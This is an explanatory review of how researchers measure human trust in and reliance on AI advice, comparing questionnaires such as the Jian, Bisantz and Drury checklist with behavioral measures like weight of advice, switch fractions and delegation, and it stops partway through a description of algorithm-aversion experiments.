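# Measuring human trust and reliance on AI: questionnaires versus behavioral measures

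## What trust and reliance are, and how experiments measure them

People take advice from AI systems on health, law, code and personal decisions, and researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether they take too much of it or too little. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, while others observe whether people act on its output. The two methods can give very different results. In a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students adopted the answer of an assistant with a record of wrong answers on 61% of final trials. When asked just afterward how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 on a 7-point scale.

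The ratings alone suggest that the students had learned to discount the assistant, but the final answers alone suggest that most of them had not.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

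The last part of the definition matters for experiments because trust requires an uncertain outcome and something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of measurement methods, describes how experimenters give participants something to lose, such as a performance bonus that depends on a simulated pasteurization plant or a convoy that may come under simulated attack. A study in which a wrong answer has no consequences for the participant arguably fails to measure trust in this sense, whatever instrument it uses.

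Other definitions of trust were in use in 2004. The most cited one, from research on organizations, was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some authors called the risky act itself trust. Lee and See separated these ideas using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance, the act of using the automation, as a behavior. They wrote that "Trust guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

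Some researchers instead treat the adoption of advice as "demonstrated trust", as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. On that usage, the students in the opening example both trusted and distrusted the assistant. Lee and See's usage avoids this contradiction by separating attitude from behavior. The students had a low opinion of the assistant but followed it anyway, and researchers can investigate why.

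Suppose a driver is using a navigation app to get to the station. Her trust is her expectation that the app will get her there in time. The app's trustworthiness is how good its routes are, regardless of her opinion. She relies on the app when she follows its directions. She may distrust it because it once sent her to a closed bridge, but still follow it because she is late and has no map. She may also trust it but ignore it on the way home because she knows the road. Neither her trust nor her reliance is evidence that the route is good. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence as trustworthiness.

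### When reliance is appropriate

Lee and See discuss an accident in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In their opposite example, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the controllers' benefit.

Overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its output when it is right. Both are behaviors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-generated code with security holes. This is overreliance even if the programmer was wary of the tool. Because overreliance involves only wrong output, the rate at which people follow advice is not a rate of overreliance. The 61% in the opening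 example includes both good and bad decisions, because the assistant's final answer was correct for about half of the participants.

Appropriate reliance is following correct output and rejecting incorrect output because one can tell them apart. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One person accepts every answer and gets 90 right. A second person accepts 80 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 incorrect ones, and so gets 88 right. Only the second person can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis would say that the first merely complies with the system. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, uses the correctness of the final decision as its main score for appropriate reliance, and the first person would score slightly higher on it. The experiment's secondary analysis would show the difference between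 the two people, because it separates accepting from overriding and correct advice from incorrect.

People often cannot tell whether a particular answer is right, but they may still know which kinds of cases the system tends to handle better than they do. That is enough for calibrated deference, which means deferring to a system more often in the cases where it is more likely than oneself to be right. Two of the ideas behind this concept come from Lee and See. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

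Suppose a diagnostic system is right 95% of the time on common conditions and 45% of the time on rare ones, and the two kinds of case are equally frequent. If a doctor expects it to be right 70% of the time on every case, her trust matches the system's average accuracy but has no resolution, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. If she is right 60% of the time on both kinds herself, she will get 70% of cases right by always following the system, 60% by always following her own judgment, and 77.5% by following the system only on common conditions. To use the last strategy, she needs an estimate of her own accuracy as well as the system's, and no question about her trust in the system will reveal whether she has one.

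### A judge-advisor trial, step by step

Most experiments on AI advice use a judge-advisor design, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. Psychologists developed this design to study advice between people. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, versions with an AI system as the advisor became common around 2020.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out a typical trial:

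1. The participant reads a profile of some individual.
2. She makes one of two possible predictions about that individual and rates her confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's prediction appears with a written explanation. She has to select the features that the AI highlighted, so that the experimenters know she has read it.
4. She makes her final prediction and rates her confidence again.

If a participant first answers "yes", sees the AI predict "no", and changes her answer to "no", the experimenters record a switch. The switch counts as correct reliance if the AI was right and overreliance if it was wrong. If she keeps her "yes", that counts as underreliance if the AI was right and justified self-reliance if it was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a trial provides no information about reliance if her first answer was already "no", because she would probably have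 given the same final answer without advice. A simple count of how often final answers match the AI's advice still includes such trials.

Each trial therefore yields a behavioral score, taken from step 4 and usually based on a comparison with step 2. Participants normally fill in a trust questionnaire after the last trial or between blocks of trials, because answering a dozen questions during step 3 would interrupt the task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* scores reliance on each trial and collects trust ratings once, at the end. Questions about a person's general readiness to trust machines belong before the first trial, so that experience with the system being tested can't affect the answers. Sensors record bodily signals from start to finish, but the readings relevant to trust come mainly from the time between when the advice appears and when the participant gives a final answer, or from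 the moment when feedback reveals an error.

One session produces one trust rating per person, perhaps thirty reliance scores, and many thousands of gaze or skin readings. To compare them, researchers usually average the more frequent measures into one value per person. In an example from Kohn and colleagues, someone who complies four times and refuses once gets a "trust rate" of 0.8. That average doesn't show whether the person refused the one piece of bad advice.

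The design also needs a clear separation between the person's own answer and the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a long exchange with a chatbot often lacks this separation, because the person may not have formed an answer before the conversation began to influence their thinking.

### Three families of measure

Kohn and colleagues searched the literature on trust in automation up to June 2020 and sorted the measures they found into three types. Their tables list 16 self-report measures, 9 behavioral measures and 4 physiological measures.

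| Family | What researchers record | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A person's answers about the system, or about their own attitudes | A 12-item trust checklist; a single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" | Questions interrupt the task, or come afterwards and depend on memory |
| Behavioral | What a person does with the system | Agreeing with a recommendation, delegating a task, double-checking, sending money in a trust game | Workload and risk also change behavior |
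| Physiological | Bodily responses during the task | Gaze, skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity | Stress and mental effort can produce the same signals |

The review then matches each family of measures to a part of the trust process. It treats self-report and physiological measures as attempts to measure the attitude, and behavioral measures as records of risk-taking, which follows from both the attitude and the person's sense of the danger. Kohn and colleagues concede that behavioral measures are not, strictly speaking, measures of trust. They recommend pairing them with self-report, because a person who follows a system's advice may trust it or may be too busy to do anything else. The matching is mostly the reviewers' own judgment, since few of the measures' designers had tied them to a model of trust.

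The boundaries between types of measure are also unclear. Kohn and colleagues class gaze as physiological, but add that looking at the automation to check on it is much the same as verifying its work, which they class as behavior. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) lists eye-fixation duration among the behavioral indicators. Terms vary too. In research on alarms, "compliance" often means responding to an alert, while "reliance" has the narrower sense of leaving the system alone as long as it stays silent.

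### Some terms from statistics

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. It is positive if people who report more trust also tend to follow more advice, and 0 if the two have no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance, or spread, in one measure that the other accounts for. For example, if trust ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how often people follow advice, the ratings account for 9% of the variance in how often they follow it.

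A correlation between ratings and reliance does not depend on the average level of either. Everyone in a study could rate a system poorly and follow it most of the time, and the correlation could be perfect if those who rated it slightly higher followed it slightly more. In the opening example, the rating of 2.5 need not contradict the following rate of 61%, because the two scales share no unit. Across the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed the better-rated assistants more often.

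The reliability of an instrument is its consistency, though researchers also use the word for how often an AI system is right. One common check is internal consistency, which is whether people who score high on one item of a questionnaire also score high on the others. This check requires more than one question. Low reliability also weakens observed correlations. In the standard formula, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8 and the behavioral score's reliability is 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.38, and the variance explained falls from 36% to 14%. A weak correlation between trust ratings and behavior can therefore mean that trust is only weakly related to behavior, or just that one of the two measures is noisy.

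Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is said to measure. A trust questionnaire could give highly consistent results and yet measure how much people like the interface. This is hard to rule out because trust is a latent variable, meaning that nobody can observe it directly, and there is no agreed standard to check a new instrument against. Researchers instead check whether different measures of trust agree with each other, but when the measures disagree, it is often unclear which one is wrong.

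A factor is a group of questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together, which researchers take as a sign that they share an underlying cause. The 12-item checklist in the table has items about trust and items about distrust, which its designers treated as opposite ends of one scale. Kohn and colleagues cite later work in which the two kinds of item formed separate factors. If that is right, a person can score high on both, and a single total score would not show this.

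### Five views on what to measure

Researchers have argued for five kinds of measure: questionnaires, changes in people's answers after advice, trust games played for money, signals from the eyes, body and brain, and reliance scored against whether the advice was correct. They disagree about whether it is more important to measure trust as an attitude or reliance as a behavior, whether people can report their own attitudes accurately, whether a measure means much when nothing is at stake, and whether the rate at which people follow advice can be interpreted without knowing how often the advice was right.

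## The case for questionnaires

Researchers who favor questionnaires start from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. On that definition, people can report their own trust, but others can only infer it. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a review of 83 papers, uses the example of a seriously ill patient to show why observing behavior is not enough. The patient may follow her doctor's suggestion because she expects the treatment to work, or because she has no other option. She may also trust the doctor but go without treatment because she cannot pay for it. An observer who equated taking the treatment with trust could therefore overestimate or underestimate her trust. Haste can also make people follow advice they do not trust.

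Trust can also change while behavior stays the same. Kohn and colleagues describe how John Lee and Neville Moray asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves. Lee and Moray predicted that operators use the automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 8 to 6 on a 10-point scale after a fault, while her self-confidence stays at 5. She keeps the automation on, so a record of her behavior shows no change. But the two ratings show that she is closer to switching it off, and a second fault like the first would probably make her do so.

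The case for questionnaires is that a direct answer, even with its errors, is better evidence of an attitude than an act with several possible causes. Kohn and colleagues accept that participants find it hard to put a precise value on their trust, but the argument doesn't require them to. Of the 66 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 56 used questionnaires and 25 used records of behavior. Questionnaires are more common partly because they take little time to set up.

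### How Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their checklist

The most cited questionnaire in this field is a 12-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in a journal article in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues had already described how they built it in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They objected that earlier researchers had chosen questions to fit their own theories of trust, and had assumed without testing that distrust is the opposite of trust and that people trust machines in the same way as they trust each other.

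Jian and colleagues began by collecting 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. They asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to judge whether each word had to do with trust. The students also described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied more words. After dropping words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous ("assertion" struck some students as positive and others as negative), the researchers had 96 left.

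In the second study, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. The words closest to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity", and three of those were also in the top five for trust between people. Words with high ratings for trust had low ratings for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension and that a single scale could measure both.

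The correlation makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. It compares words by their average ratings across many people, and no participant rated the words for both trust and distrust. It shows that English speakers regard the two terms as opposites, but not that a person who is suspicious of a particular system must also have little confidence in it.

In the third study, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words most strongly related to trust, positively or negatively. The pairs included "love" and "sneaky", and rating them all took each person one to two hours. A cluster analysis then sorted the words into 12 groups by similarity, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group. "Cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome. "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love"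 became "The system is reliable".

The last example shows how much the researchers relied on their own judgment at this step, because "reliable" leaves out most of what honesty and love have in common. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, says that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves. It also suggests that the groups behind the items come from the ratings of trust between people. The published diagrams support this, since the order of words in the table of items matches the diagram for trust between people, not the one for trust in machines. If that is more than a labeling mistake, the best-known scale of trust in automation is structured around how people trust each other.

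Jian and colleagues called their scale, now the field's standard questionnaire, "proposed" and set out how to validate it against behavior. They suggested letting a system's performance get worse and checking whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower.

### The 12 items and how to score them

Five of the statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system," and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable." Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.

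Suppose a nurse has spent a week with software that suggests drug doses. She answers the distrust items 2, 1, 3, 5 and 2, where the 5 is for the item about being wary. Reversed, these become 6, 7, 5, 3 and 6, which add up to 27. She answers the trust items 5, 4, 4, 6, 6, 5 and 2, which add up to 32. Her total is 59, and dividing it by the 12 items gives a score of about 4.9.

Suppose a user answers 2 to the item "I am familiar with the system". If that answer rises to 6 over the next month and her other answers stay the same, her trust score will go up by a third of a point, although she thinks no better of the software than before.

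A colleague could get the same 4.9 in a different way. He answers 1 to every distrust item, which gives 35 after reversal, and his answers to the trust items add up to only 24. He doesn't suspect the software of deceiving him but doubts that it works well, while she finds it dependable but remains wary. Researchers can distinguish these attitudes by reporting separate trust and distrust scores. The validation study *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) supports this approach, since it also found two separate factors.

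### Other scales and when people answer them

Later authors wrote questionnaires for particular machines or started from a theory of what trust consists of. *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* (2020), a companion to the review by Vereschak and colleagues, reprints several of them. The table compares the checklist with six other questionnaires. The last column shows when to give each one, based on the wording of its items if nobody has specified a time.

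| Scale | Items | What people rate | When they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Trust and distrust of a system | After a block of trials or at the end |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | A decision aid's reliability, competence and understandability, plus faith in it and attachment to it | After use |
| Körber | 19 | A system's competence, how well they understand it, its developers' intentions, familiarity, trust | Mostly after use |
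| Merritt | 6 | A system's competence and consistency, and trust in it | After receiving its advice |
| Schaefer | 40, or 14 in the short form | How often a robot will behave in a given way | Before and after use |
| Hoffman and colleagues | A selection from earlier scales | An AI system that explains its output | Repeatedly during use, and at the end |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | 25 | Five dimensions of trust, plus trust overall | After reading a short scenario |

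Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's scale for intelligent decision aids has five items for each of five facets of trust. Some items go well beyond an expectation that the system will help. One attachment item is about whether the person would feel a loss if the system were unavailable, and one faith item is about whether she believes the system rather than herself when she is unsure. The faith item comes close to asking her how often she relies on the system, so if her answer matches what she does, the match is partly between two reports of the same behavior.

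Moritz Körber's questionnaire also covers the people behind the system. Its items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), include "The developers are trustworthy" and a warning to be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. An average over all 19 items therefore mixes opinions of the product, the company and automation in general. Kohn and colleagues report that earlier studies have focused on the parts about reliability and trust, which are easier to interpret.

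Stephanie Merritt's six-statement questionnaire is the simplest of the set, with no distrust or reverse-scored items. Respondents say, for example, whether they can depend on the system and have confidence in its advice.

Kristin Schaefer's questionnaire asks respondents to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will function successfully, make errors or provide appropriate information, rather than how they feel about it. For some items, researchers can compare the estimate with the robot's actual performance, which they can't do with a 7-point rating. If a person expects a robot to make errors on 30% of its tasks and it makes them on 10%, she overestimates its error rate by 20 percentage points. Other items, such as how often the robot will be friendly, have no record to compare the answer with.

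In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) compiled a trust scale for AI systems that explain their own output. Most of its items come from a questionnaire by Béatrice Cahour and Jean-François Forzy, and some of those also appear in the Jian checklist. They objected mainly that researchers gave the existing scales once, after the task, as if trust were a fixed end state. They recommended asking selected items after single trials and giving the full scale partway through and at the end. A user may rightly trust a system for one task and mistrust it for another, and a single score at the end averages the two.

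The most recent scale in the table was written to measure trust in AI. Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) tested it on a range of written scenarios and found one general trust factor plus five narrower factors, each measured by five items. A researcher can therefore report an overall score and see which narrower factor accounts for a difference between two systems.

The meaning of a trust rating depends on when people give it. Before using a system, people can report only their disposition toward machines or their expectations of that system. Researchers often measure the disposition with a six-item scale by Merritt and Daniel Ilgen. Kohn and colleagues note that disposition influences trust less as people gain experience with the system, so a score from the first day is a poor guide to trust a month later.

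Some experimenters ask people using an AI system only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. People can answer this dozens of times in a session, though the answers show only the direction of change and not the level of trust.

People who answer a questionnaire after using an AI system give a summary judgment from memory, and Vereschak and colleagues warn that a mistake near the end of the session can lower it. Asking after use is still the most common choice. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires in their review, 22 used them after the interaction, 13 after every trial, and 5 before and after with the same questions.

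Repeated questionnaires can show how trust changes with experience. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their ratings on the Jian checklist rose steeply after the first drive and leveled off at the fifth. A single rating after the tenth drive would not have shown whether their trust came from reading the manual or from using the system.

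### Stakes and positive expectations

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed definitions of trust from several disciplines and identified three elements: trust is an attitude, it requires vulnerability, and it requires positive expectations. Because trust is an attitude, it makes sense to measure it by asking people. But the task that comes before the questions must make participants vulnerable and let them form positive expectations. Otherwise, even a well-written questionnaire can measure something other than trust.

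Suppose a patient has little to lose by following her doctor's suggestion, because her illness is mild and the treatment is unlikely to have serious side effects. If she takes the treatment without a second thought, Vereschak and colleagues would say she has confidence in the suggestion. If her illness were severe and the treatment risky, she might look into alternatives first. If she then accepted the treatment, they would call it trust.

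The same distinction applies to an experiment in which two groups label photographs with an AI system's help. The first group gets a flat fee, and the second loses money for each error. People in both groups may answer 6 to the same questionnaire item, "I can trust the system", and their answers look comparable. Both groups expect the system to be right, but only the second has reported trust as Lee and See define it, because its members have staked their pay on that expectation.

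Twelve of the studies in the review had nothing at stake. Of 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, mostly money and sometimes a delay or a tedious puzzle after a wrong decision. Forty-eight used virtual consequences, such as game points or a simulated car crash. Vereschak and colleagues leave open whether virtual losses make people feel vulnerable, since participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the situation's credibility 1.5 out of 7.

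Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and to decide how much of it to hand over to a robo-advisor, a program that invests money for its users. Some read that an agency had certified the program, others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and others received no assurance. The assurances made almost no difference to the ratings of trust or to the sums invested. Perhaps such assurances do not impress people, but the participants also had little reason to care whether the program was safe, because they could not lose any money of their own. Measuring behavior instead of ratings would not settle this, because the imaginary investment put no real money at risk either.

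Trust also requires positive expectations. Someone who follows advice she expects to be bad does not trust it, and her low rating may express distrust rather than low trust. Experimenters create positive expectations by stating the system's accuracy, keeping its first recommendations free of errors, or making it accurate enough overall. Vereschak and colleagues cite 60% to 70% accuracy as the usual minimum for decision-support systems, though they think even 80% would be too low in medicine.

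Vereschak and colleagues advise against these preparations when the purpose is to evaluate a particular system, because the introduction would bias the result. On a questionnaire, a participant who has just read that a system is "reliable" and then rates the statement "The system is reliable" may be repeating what the experimenter told her.

Low-stakes studies are worth running because people often use AI when little depends on it, and adding a bonus creates a situation they seldom face. But the ratings from these studies still don't measure trust, and researchers can report them as "confidence" without losing anything.

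### What answers can show that actions cannot

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a laptop and the customer buys a different one. She may think the assistant knows little about laptops, or she may suspect that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. The sales record is the same in both cases, but the company would have to fix different problems. Better laptop data might address her doubts about the assistant's knowledge, but it would not address a suspicion that the recommendation was paid for.

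A questionnaire can measure people's opinions of an assistant's ability and its motives separately, with questions about each. Many researchers take their categories from a 1995 model of trust in organizations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who distinguished perceived ability from benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Everett, Claessens and colleagues reviewed research on trust in AI and likewise concluded that such trust concerns both morality and performance. An experimenter could also separate the two opinions through behavior, for example by telling only some customers that the assistant earns a commission and comparing what the two groups buy. But she would have to suspect the motive in advance, and records of ordinary product use contain no such comparison.

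Some machines may not have a character to rate, but most people asked whether a thermostat has integrity will still circle a number. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a 16-item scale for robots by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, therefore lets respondents mark a question as not applicable. Kohn and colleagues also point to Lee and See's substitutes for the three human qualities, which are how well the automation performs, how it works, and why its designers built it. With these, a person can judge a thermostat's purpose without assuming it has good will.

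Researchers can also give questionnaires to people who have never used the system. A pedestrian does not operate a driverless car, and a patient does not operate the software her doctor consults, so researchers cannot record whether either one accepts or overrides the system's decisions. Both may still have strong views. One questionnaire in the supplementary materials has pedestrians rate, among other things, how comfortable they would feel if their family crossed the road in front of driverless cars.

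People also form opinions about a system before they use it. In Walker and colleagues' model, drivers build initial trust from the media and from people they know, and this trust influences whether they rely on the system the first time they drive with it. Researchers who study only a released product's logs miss everyone whose initial trust was too low to try it.

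## The case for advice-taking and switch rates

Researchers who favor behavioral measures argue that AI advice helps or harms people through what its users do with it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiographer who uses a decision aid to diagnose a tumor. Her diagnosis leads to the treatment, so it arguably matters far more than her opinion of the aid. If she calls the aid unreliable but copies its wrong diagnosis, the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

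People also don't always act on their opinions. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) cite research in which people stuck to an intuitive judgment while admitting that another was more likely to be correct. Someone like this could praise an advisor on a questionnaire and then ignore its advice.

Recording behavior also has practical advantages. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider questionnaires too intrusive for real work. Software can log a user's choices without interrupting her. Researchers can record behavior even when nobody can say which answer is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, makes this point about personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer.

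Advocates of questionnaires object that a patient may follow advice only because she has no other option. That explanation is less plausible in a judge-advisor experiment, because the participant has just given her own answer and is free to keep it. The experiment still doesn't show why she changed her answer, but researchers who mainly want to predict or prevent harm may need to know only that she changed it.

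### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, an AI system advises 140, and she settles on 120. The advice was 40 coins above her first guess and she moved up by 20, so the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her answer of 100, and 1 if she had adopted 140.

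Love and colleagues report that studies of this kind typically find an average weight of about 0.3, which means that people favor their own judgment. Whether 0.3 is too low depends on the advisor. When the advisor is one randomly chosen person, averaging the two answers is generally most accurate, which gives a weight of 0.5. The best weight is higher if the advisor is much more accurate than the person receiving the advice, and lower if much less accurate.

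The formula fails when the advice equals the initial answer, because it divides by zero. Researchers have to drop the trial or score it another way, even though the advice may have made the participant more confident. Advice very close to the initial answer can produce extreme weights. If the participant guesses 100, the AI advises 101 and she ends on 104, the weight is 4, which can distort an average over many ordinary trials.

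A final answer can also overshoot the advice or move away from it. If the initial answer is 100 and the advice is 140, a final answer of 150 gives a weight of 1.25, and a final answer of 90 gives −0.25. Logg and colleagues followed earlier research in changing values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This stops a few extreme trials from dominating the average, but it treats people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it. If many participants suspected an AI of bias and moved the other way, the adjusted average would not show their reaction.

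Two people with the same average weight can also use advice differently. One might move 30% of the way toward the advice on every trial, while the other keeps her own answer on seven trials out of ten and fully adopts the advice on the other three. Both have an average weight of 0.3, but only the first combines the advice with their own answer. When Jack Soll and Richard Larrick plotted the weights from individual trials, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. This suggests that people sometimes ignore advice, sometimes average it with their own answer and sometimes adopt it outright.

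It is also unclear whether people give less weight to advice that is far from their own answer. Love and colleagues cite one study in which nearby advice had more influence, another in which distant advice did, and Logg and colleagues' experiments, in which distance made no difference. They suspect that averaging over participants combined people who used different strategies.

To separate these strategies, Love and colleagues had 89 people make many estimates of the proportion of blue and orange in a moving display. After each estimate, a bot gave its own, the participant answered again, and the screen showed the true proportion. For each participant, they plotted the change in answer against the distance between the first answer and the advice. A straight line with a slope of 0.5 means that the participant consistently moved halfway to the bot's estimate, while a line that flattens out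 means that the participant discounted distant advice. Some participants discounted distant advice and others gave it extra weight, but simple averaging described the group best. Fitting a line over many trials also avoids dividing by a tiny distance in any single trial.

### Agreement and switching

Weight of advice does not suit yes-or-no questions, because a person can't move halfway from "yes" to "no". Researchers count matches or changes instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overestimates of their own competence affect reliance, uses two such measures:

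- agreement fraction = final decisions that match the system's advice / all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the system's answer / decisions with initial disagreement

The agreement fraction includes answers that people would have given without the AI system. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each judge 100 insurance claims with the same system. None of them changes an answer that already matches the AI's.

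| Reviewer | Initial answers that match the AI's | Initial disagreements | Switches to the AI's answer | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Ben | 80 | 20 | 5 | 85% | 25% |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75% | 50% |

Anna never changes her mind, but her final decisions match the AI's more often than those of Carla, who switches to the AI's answer in half of the cases where she initially disagreed with it. The agreement fraction is the share of initial matches plus the product of the share of initial disagreements and the switch fraction. For Ben, that is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, of which 0.80 comes from cases where he already agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. *Why not both?* (2023), an experiment on explanations and uncertainty, also concludes that switching is a stronger indicator of reliance than agreement.

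The switch fraction requires an initial answer, so researchers can't calculate it if participants see the advice from the start. It is undefined for a participant who never disagrees with the AI, and unstable for one who rarely does. Someone with two disagreements can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. On a question with more than two options, a participant may also change her answer to a third option that the AI didn't recommend, which isn't a switch to the AI's answer.

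Authors also use different denominators, so two papers could report very different switch rates for the same behavior. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the initial answer differs from the AI's, as the formula above does. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice. If the denominator is all decisions, Ben's score falls from 25% to 5%.

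Raees and Papangelis found each of the two fractions in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and they object that neither shows whether the advice was right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, participants who knew nothing about their AI advisor's quality switched to its answer at statistically equivalent rates whether it was good, mediocre or poor. When the researchers disclosed its quality, participants switched less often with the mediocre and poor advisors and about as often with the good one. The original switch rate was therefore reasonable for the good advisor but too high for the others. Other scores, including relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), take correctness into account.

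### Delegating, checking and paying

People also rely on a system when they hand it a task without giving an answer of their own. Okamura and Yamada had participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could leave the inspection to the drone or check the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and people could judge the images correctly more than 75% of the time.

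Like Lee and Moray, Okamura and Yamada assume that people delegate when they trust the automation more than themselves. If a participant chooses automatic inspection, that suggests she expects the drone to do better than she would, but not by how much. This assumes she isn't delegating just to save effort. Even so, tracking these choices let the software detect possible overreliance while people worked. If a participant kept choosing automatic inspection in bad weather, the software could show a warning without asking how much she trusted the drone.

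Delegation can be a stricter test of trust than accepting visible advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw the AI's prediction before deciding. Others had to choose whether to delegate to the AI without seeing its prediction, so they had to rely on their expectations of the system rather than on whether the prediction looked plausible.

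Some experiments let people choose a level of automation. A drone operator might ask the software to flag possible potholes, to write a report for her approval, or to file the report by itself. Her choice gives researchers more information than a choice between manual and automatic would, but it still depends on both her opinion of the software and her willingness to do the work herself.

Researchers can also record whether people check an AI's output. For example, a user might accept ten answers from an assistant that lists its sources, but open the sources for only two. She may have already known some of the facts in the other eight, so a low rate of checking isn't always careless. Response time is also ambiguous. A user who accepts a page of advice within two seconds can hardly have read it, but a two-minute delay may reflect doubt, care or distraction.

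A participant's willingness to pay for advice shows how much she expects it to improve her accuracy. Suppose she earns $1 for a correct answer and thinks she has a 60% chance of getting it right by herself. If she cares only about her average earnings, paying 15 cents for the AI's answer makes sense only if she expects the AI to be right more than 75% of the time. But charging a fee may also increase the reliance the experimenter is trying to measure. Logg and colleagues cite research in which paying for advice made people give it more weight.

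### Avoiding algorithms after seeing them err

Two influential sets of experiments recorded behavior and are often cited for opposite conclusions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people avoid a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real past students' applications to predict how well those students had done relative to their classmates. They also had access to a model built from the same kind of data.

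Participants were split into four groups of about 90. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made ten more forecasts, with a $1 bonus for each one within 5 percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten.

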